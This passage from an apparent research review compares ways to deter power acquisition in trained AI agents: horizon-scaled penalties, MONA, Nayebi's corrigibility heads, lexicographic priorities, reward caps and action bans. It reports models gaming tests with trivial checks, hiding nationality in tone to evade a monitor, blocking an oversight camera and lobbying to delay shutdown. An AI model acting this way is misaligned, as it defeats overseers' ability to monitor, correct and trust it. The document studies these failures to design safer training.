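| *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* | Wording of the prompt | No | No |
| Alparslan and colleagues | Stage of training | No | No |
| Anthropic's cheating experiment | Whether training rewards cheating | No | No |
| Anthropic's restraint experiment | Number of tasks that reward stopping | No, it varies a reward for restraint | No |
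| The 2026 incidents | Nothing under the researchers' control | No | No |

Overman and Bayati's game tests, which adjusted a penalty during use, kept their runs at 100 steps and so didn't vary the horizon either.

Part of the method has already been used on a different problem. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) trained small language models on logic puzzles with penalties of 0, 1, 2, 5 and 10 for wrong answers, keeping all other training settings the same and letting the models decline to answer. If a correct answer earns 1 and declining earns 0, a penalty of 10 makes answering worthwhile only when the model is at least 91% sure. Researchers can compare this threshold with the model's behavior.

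A test for power would also include the horizon as a factor. Without discounting, the power in the running example is worth 0.1 per remaining step. The table shows which choice scores higher under the objective when the agent has one chance to acquire the power.

| One-off penalty | 20 steps remain (power worth 2) | 200 steps remain (worth 20) | 2,000 steps remain (worth 200) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Acquire | Acquire | Acquire |
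| 10 | Abstain | Acquire | Acquire |
| 100 | Abstain | Abstain | Acquire |
| 1,000 | Abstain | Abstain | Abstain |

If trained agents followed this pattern, the penalty needed to deter them would grow in proportion to the horizon, and developers could use the break-even formula to set it. If a penalty of 10 deterred agents at all three horizon lengths, that would support Turner's view that training can instil restraint without the agent calculating returns. If agents still acquired power in the bottom row, the training method would be at fault, since the objective favours abstaining there.

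Two other penalties would serve as checks. A holding penalty of 0.2 per step should deter the agent at all three lengths, while a penalty refunded at the end of the episode should not deter it at any length. The agents would also have to acquire power fairly often early in training for the penalty to affect what they learn. GRPO's normalisation would not change the predictions in the table, but it would largely erase the difference between penalties of 100 and 1,000.

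The researchers could then offer the trained agents kinds of power that training never penalised. An agent that has learned not to create administrator accounts might still copy a password. The researchers would need many episodes to show that the rate of acquisition is low, because an agent that abstained in 3,000 independent episodes could still have a true rate as high as about one in 1,000.

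## Shorter planning horizons and strict priorities

The penalty needed to deter power acquisition would not grow with the planning horizon if training ignored an action's later rewards, or if safety always took precedence over the task. Researchers have developed both ideas as alternatives to a larger penalty.

### Training each action on its own reward

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, describe a training method from Google DeepMind called myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action that maximises

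immediate reward + expected value of (γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …)

MONA replaces all the later rewards with approval, an overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be:

immediate reward + approval

The overseer makes this forecast without seeing what the action leads to. The agent can still learn long plans, but training reinforces each step only if it brings immediate reward or the overseer expects it to help.

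In the running example, the extra 0.1 starts one step after the agent acquires the power, so the immediate reward is 1 either way. Under ordinary training, the return is 109.9 with the power and 100 without it, so the break-even penalty is 9.9. MONA counts only the immediate reward and the overseer's approval. Since the immediate rewards are equal, the break-even penalty falls to zero, and a disapproval of 0.01 is enough to deter the agent at any gamma.

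However, MONA also excludes later penalties. If auditors discover an administrator account weeks after the agent created it and penalise the agent then, the penalty doesn't discourage creating accounts. A holding penalty can still encourage the agent to give up an account it has, but to discourage the agent from creating one, the overseer has to disapprove at the step where it does so.

Developers can choose a horizon between these extremes by counting the rewards from the next M steps and nothing beyond them except approval. With gamma at 0.99, the power in the running example is worth 0.95 if M is 10 and 6.3 if M is 100.

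The length of a step matters too, because MONA doesn't affect gains within a step. If developers treat 20 steps of the running example as one, an agent that acquires power at the start collects the extra 0.1 another 19 times before the step ends, for a gain of 1.9. Farquhar and colleagues recommend making steps small enough that no single step can do unacceptable damage. That may be hard when one command can create an administrator account.

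They also prove that a MONA agent's objective gives it no incentive to influence later states or rewards. The agent still has an incentive to influence its current approval, for example by making a bad action look useful.

### The MONA experiments

In one experiment, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were correct, but not on how much of the problem they covered. After about 500 updates of ordinary training, the model wrote the same trivial test ten times. When the problem was to sort a list, it tested only a list already in order and submitted a program that returned its input unchanged.

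MONA used the same rewards but did not let the program's reward influence how the model wrote tests. Over ten runs of each method, the MONA models earned less measured reward but wrote programs that did better on separate, high-quality tests. The researchers had told the model to act as a "bad programmer" so that training had something to improve, and they believe this instruction also affected what the model explored.

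Their loan experiment is more relevant to penalties because it combined a penalty at one step with a gain at the next. The model summarised a loan application and then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. In the made-up data, nationality predicted the rewarded decision perfectly, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised summaries that mentioned nationality.

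The highest average reward possible without using nationality was 0.4. MONA roughly reached it. Ordinary training exceeded it, even though the monitor's average penalty was below 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1. The model with ordinary training had learned to convey nationality through tone, describing the same finances more negatively for English applicants than for Welsh ones. When the researchers swapped the nationalities, its reward fell sharply, while the MONA model's barely changed.

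In one run, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally reversed the penalty's sign, which rewarded the model for mentioning nationality. The results were much the same. They suspect the model already rarely mentioned nationality, so the penalty seldom applied. A larger penalty would probably not have helped, since the monitor did not flag the tone as a violation.

The third experiment, Camera Dropbox, used a grid of 16 squares and episodes of up to 50 steps. An agent earned 1 for each box it pushed into a hole and lost 0.01 per step. A camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in, but the agent could block the camera with one box and then push both boxes into the hole. Blocking the camera is a small example of acquiring power, since it removes a form of oversight and makes a later gain possible. A one-off penalty of 1 for blocking the camera would also have removed the incentive to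 block it, but the designers would have had to think of adding that penalty.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports the final rates from the original experiment's published data and adds small tests in which a trained classifier supplied the approval.

| Training | Blocks camera and scores twice | Pushes in one box as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA, ideal approval | 0% | 99.9% |
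| MONA, best learned approval | 0% | 11.9% |

The ideal approval came from a policy that already solved the task in the intended way, so the overseer in effect knew the answer. When Farquhar and colleagues added random errors to the approval, the agent often needed a longer horizon to complete the task, and longer horizons made blocking the camera more likely. Even with large errors, the researchers could still find a horizon that gave good performance without any blocking.

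The last row is weak evidence that learned approval is safe. Heath trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and ran most settings only once. As Heath points out, an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to cheat.

Another test suggests that MONA does more than keep agents from discovering a bad strategy. An agent that always blocked the camera at the start learned to stop when trained with MONA, though this result may depend on good approval. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) trained language models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on text versions of small gridworlds. The models settled on strategies that earned reward quickly before they had tried the safe one, and assigning credit to individual actions more precisely didn't fix this. Those experiments did not test MONA, but they suggest that changing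 how rewards are assigned to actions may not help if the agent never tries a better action.

Farquhar and colleagues also tested an auction in which two agents could collude to keep prices low. Agents trained in the ordinary way never settled into collusion, so the experiment could not show whether MONA prevents it. The experiments with clear results used either two-step tasks or a tiny grid, and none let an agent accumulate resources over a long task.

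### Approval that favours power

An overseer may think that power is useful. Suppose the overseer in the running example forecasts all the reward that will follow each choice, discounts it correctly and gives the result as approval. Acquiring the power then scores 1 + 108.9 = 109.9 and leaving it alone scores 1 + 99 = 100, which restores the full gain of 9.9. Farquhar and colleagues prove more generally that MONA with perfect forecasts of the best attainable return produces a policy that is optimal under ordinary training. They offer this as evidence that MONA can perform well, but it also means that approval can restore an incentive that a short horizon removes.

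The overseer can avoid this by basing approval on the reward a well-behaved agent would go on to earn. Approval in Camera Dropbox worked this way, and a well-behaved agent gains nothing from a blocked camera. In the running example, an overseer who assumes that the agent will never use unauthorised power would forecast the same future reward whether or not the agent acquires it.

Approval can also favour gaining power if it depends on results. In another version of the loan task, a frozen copy of the model made the decision from each summary, and the reward for that decision served as approval for the summary. The agent again learned to convey nationality through tone, this time to sway the frozen model. Similarly, if overseers notice that agents with administrator accounts finish more tasks and begin to approve of such accounts, training will favour agents that create them.

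Farquhar and colleagues describe a range of ways to construct approval. In one of the safest, overseers predict an action's value without seeing its results. Having a market make the prediction is riskier, because traders might foresee a high reward without mentioning that the agent will get it by cheating. At the other extreme, overseers play out the whole episode and work backwards from its reward, which amounts to ordinary reinforcement learning.

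### What a shorter horizon gives up

MONA also removes the incentive for harmless long-term investments that the overseer doesn't understand. If spending a step reorganising files raised the agent's later reward by 0.1 per step, MONA wouldn't reinforce it unless the overseer saw its value. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. An agent trained on those players' approval would probably not have learned to play it.

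MONA can provably improve on its overseer. If approval equals the return an expert would go on to earn after each action, the MONA policy earns at least as much as the expert from every state. The agent can combine the expert's forecasts with its own immediate rewards and can carry out approved steps faster than a person could.

In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of the time and advised closer monitoring first. They expected developers to be able to detect misbehaviour and correct it before it did catastrophic damage. The Hugging Face incident makes that ability look less dependable, although the damage there was far from catastrophic.

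A short training horizon does not guarantee a short-sighted agent either. Language models learn to plan from human text before reinforcement learning begins, and Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a model might pursue aims that its later training did not reward. Looking further ahead also doesn't always earn an agent more reward. In one of their examples, an agent that looks one step ahead happens to take a path worth 91, while one that looks two steps ahead takes a path worth −91.

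### Nayebi's five priorities

Strict priorities rank safety above the task without changing the planning horizon. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) applies this approach to corrigibility, an agent's willingness to accept correction and shutdown. In the basic model, an agent can act at once, ask a person first, or shut itself down. The agent's reward combines five scores, which Nayebi calls heads.

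| Head | Score | Range | Example weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deference | +1 for asking first, −1 for acting without asking or shutting itself down | −1 to 1 | α₁ = 7 |
| Switch access | Minus any change in the probability that the off switch works | −1 to 0 | α₂ = 5 |
| Truthfulness | +1 if everything the agent says is true, otherwise −1 | −1 to 1 | α₃ = 4 |
| Low impact | Minus an AUP penalty, adapted for an agent that can't observe everything | −1 to 0 | α₄ = 3 |
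| Task | Ordinary task reward | −B to B | α₅ = 1 |

Nayebi calls this ordering lexicographic, after the way dictionaries sort words, but implements it as a weighted sum. The weights must decrease from α₁ to α₅ and satisfy three further conditions:

α₁ > α₃ + α₄/2 + Bα₅

α₃ > α₄/2 + Bα₅

α₄ > 2Bα₅/c

Here c is the smallest nonzero impact an action can have. If B is 1.1 and impact is either 0 or 1, then c is 1 and the right-hand sides are 6.6, 2.6 and 2.2. The example weights then satisfy all three conditions.

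The conditions come from comparing the best and worst cases. If the agent asks first instead of acting without permission, its deference score rises by 2, a weighted gain of 14. At worst, the change lowers truthfulness by 2, low impact by 1 and the task score by 2.2, for a weighted loss of 8 + 3 + 2.2 = 13.2. Asking first is therefore better by at least 0.8. The same comparison shows that telling the truth is better than lying, and low impact is better than high.

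Under Nayebi's first theorem, every optimal policy in a single round asks first, leaves the off switch working, tells the truth and minimises its impact, and only then maximises the task reward. The agent can still obtain power by asking for it. Nayebi gives an example in which a fully corrigible agent does harm because a person approves everything.

A second theorem covers learned heads. If the learned total is always within 0.01 of the true total and the agent maximises the true total perfectly, the example weights give a failure probability of at most about 11%. Reward models trained on human judgements may have errors much larger than 0.01.

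### How the weights grow with the horizon

A single violation can bring a gain that lasts for many rounds. Suppose the agent in the running example acquires its power without permission and asks first at every later step. It loses 14 once. If gamma is 0.99, it gains 9.9, so the weights deter it, but if gamma is 0.999, it gains 99.9 and the weights no longer deter it. Even if the agent also lied, disabled the switch and had the maximum impact at that step, it would lose only 30.

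The weights therefore have to grow with the horizon, and faster than a single penalty would. Suppose each score can vary by 1 per step, a violation lowers its head by 1 once, and the violation can improve every lower-priority score from the next step onwards. If gamma is 0.99, each weight must exceed 99 times the sum of all the weights below it. With a task weight of 1, the following weights work:

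| Gamma | Low impact | Truthfulness | Switch access | Deference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 10,000 | 1 million | 100 million |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 1 million | 1 billion | 1 trillion |

Developers who only wanted each safety head to outweigh the task could use the low-impact weight for all four heads. The larger weights also stop the agent from, for example, disabling the off switch once to avoid many small impacts later. But they magnify errors. At a gamma of 0.99, an error of 0.001 in the deference score would change the total by 100,000, while the task reward varies by only 1 per step.

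The planning horizon would matter much less if a violation lowered the corresponding head's value at every step until the agent reversed the violation, as with a holding penalty. Nayebi's deference head does this when an agent keeps acting without permission. But the switch head measures only the change at each step, so disabling the switch lowers its value only once.

Nayebi's own theorem for many rounds makes a more pessimistic assumption, that one violation might improve all the later scores, including the safety scores. Each safety margin, such as the 0.8 above, must then exceed

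2γ/(1 − γ) × (α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + α₄ + Bα₅)

For the example weights, this threshold is about 3,980 when gamma is 0.99. Raising the weights doesn't solve the problem, because it raises the threshold too. Nayebi acknowledges that weights alone can satisfy the condition only when gamma is below 1/2, or below 1/3 for the low-impact head in the best case.

The real limit on gamma is even lower. The margin for low impact is always less than α₄, while the bracket is more than 4α₄ because the other three safety weights are each larger than α₄. The condition therefore requires gamma to be below 1/9, which makes the effective horizon barely more than one step.

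For larger values of gamma, Nayebi suggests clipping the reward, which limits it to a fixed range. But if each step's total reward lies between −M and M, a safe choice can gain at most 2M at that step, while the later differences can still add up to 2Mγ/(1 − γ), so gamma would still have to be below 1/2 for the immediate gain to be larger. The theorem gives a sufficient condition, so agents with longer horizons may still behave well, but it doesn't guarantee that they will. Nayebi leaves the problem of automatically enlarging the gaps as gamma approaches 1 to future work.

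The guarantee for learned heads also weakens quickly over time. The bound on the probability of any violation multiplies the errors by a factor that includes the sum of 1/γᵗ over all rounds. With γ below 1/9, that sum exceeds 387 million after ten rounds. Nayebi models the gradual loss of human control as a meter from 0 to 1. For an agent that commits no violations, the theorem's upper bound on the chance that the meter passes 0.5 within 100 rounds is very weak, at about 99.9%.

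The multi-round version requires any agent the system creates to have the same five heads, which would address Armstrong's subagent problem if developers could enforce it. Nayebi proves that no procedure can determine, for every agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate corrigibility. Checking a fixed number of steps is feasible, but a check of 1,000 steps would miss an agent that first misuses its power at step 2,000.

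### A true lexicographic order

A true lexicographic order uses no weights, so nobody has to decide how much reward a given amount of safety is worth. The agent compares its options on the highest priority and considers the next one only if they tie. If acquiring power scores worse on safety, the agent won't do it, whether the power is worth 9.9 or 9.9 billion and however long the horizon.

The drawback of strict priorities is that a tiny difference in safety overrides any benefit to the task. Suppose an agent can cure a disease with a 0.10001% chance of a violation or do nothing with a 0.1% chance. Putting safety strictly first requires it to do nothing. Learned safety scores almost never tie exactly, so the task would almost never affect the agent's choice, but random errors in the scores often would.

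Developers could treat small differences in the safety score as ties, but these differences add up. An agent allowed to lower the score by 0.001 at each step can lower it by 1 over 1,000 steps. Developers could instead limit the total reduction, as in a constrained MDP.

The agent also accepts any loss on its lower priorities to improve on the highest one. If that priority were to maximise the chance that the off switch keeps working, the agent would give up any amount of task reward to gain power that helped it guard the switch. Nayebi's switch head avoids this incentive by penalising increases in that chance as well as decreases.

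### Cancelling the gain, capping it or banning the action

Developers can also try to remove the gain itself. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2020) simulates an agent that runs a car factory. The agent earns 2 for each petrol car until people press a button to stop petrol-car production, and loses 2 for each one after that. It always earns 1 for each electric car. The agent can divert some of its production into lobbying to delay the button press. With enough influence, it delays the press for the factory's whole 25-step lifetime.

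Raising the reward for electric cars after the button press to exactly 2 ends the lobbying, because the press no longer changes how much the agent can earn. At 1.5 the agent still lobbies for a later press, and at 2.5 it lobbies for an earlier one. Since designers are unlikely to find the exact figure in advance, Holtman has the agent calculate the compensation when people press the button. In the running example, the equivalent would be the break-even holding penalty of 0.1 per step. The designers still have to know which event to compensate for, and the agent has to calculate the amount correctly.

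A cap on the total task reward requires less precision. If the agent's return in the running example can't exceed 100, which it earns without the power, acquiring the power gains it nothing. If the cap is 105, the gain is 5 instead of 9.9. If the cap is 50, the agent reaches it after about 69 steps and has no further reason to work. Designers need to know roughly how much the agent can earn without the power, but they don't have to list the ways of gaining power. Farquhar and colleagues raise a similar objection to methods that aim for a good result rather than the best one, since it is hard to decide in advance how good is good enough. Even with a cap, power can make an agent more likely to reach it, so designers may still need a small penalty.

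Forbidding an action removes it from the agent's options, so the action's value no longer matters. If the surrounding software enforces the ban, it also doesn't depend on what the agent learned in training. Holtman notes that forbidding actions can be easy for limited machines. For example, designers can give a self-driving car an emergency off switch that none of the car's controls can damage. It is much harder for an advanced agent with an internet connection, because the agent could find or build new ways to act.

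Farquhar and colleagues make the same point about agents that use computers. Developers can block the command that permanently deletes a file, but the agent can usually achieve the same result in many other ways. Banning the agent from creating administrator accounts also stops it from doing jobs that need one, unless developers let it ask for permission and the person who answers can recognise a bad request.
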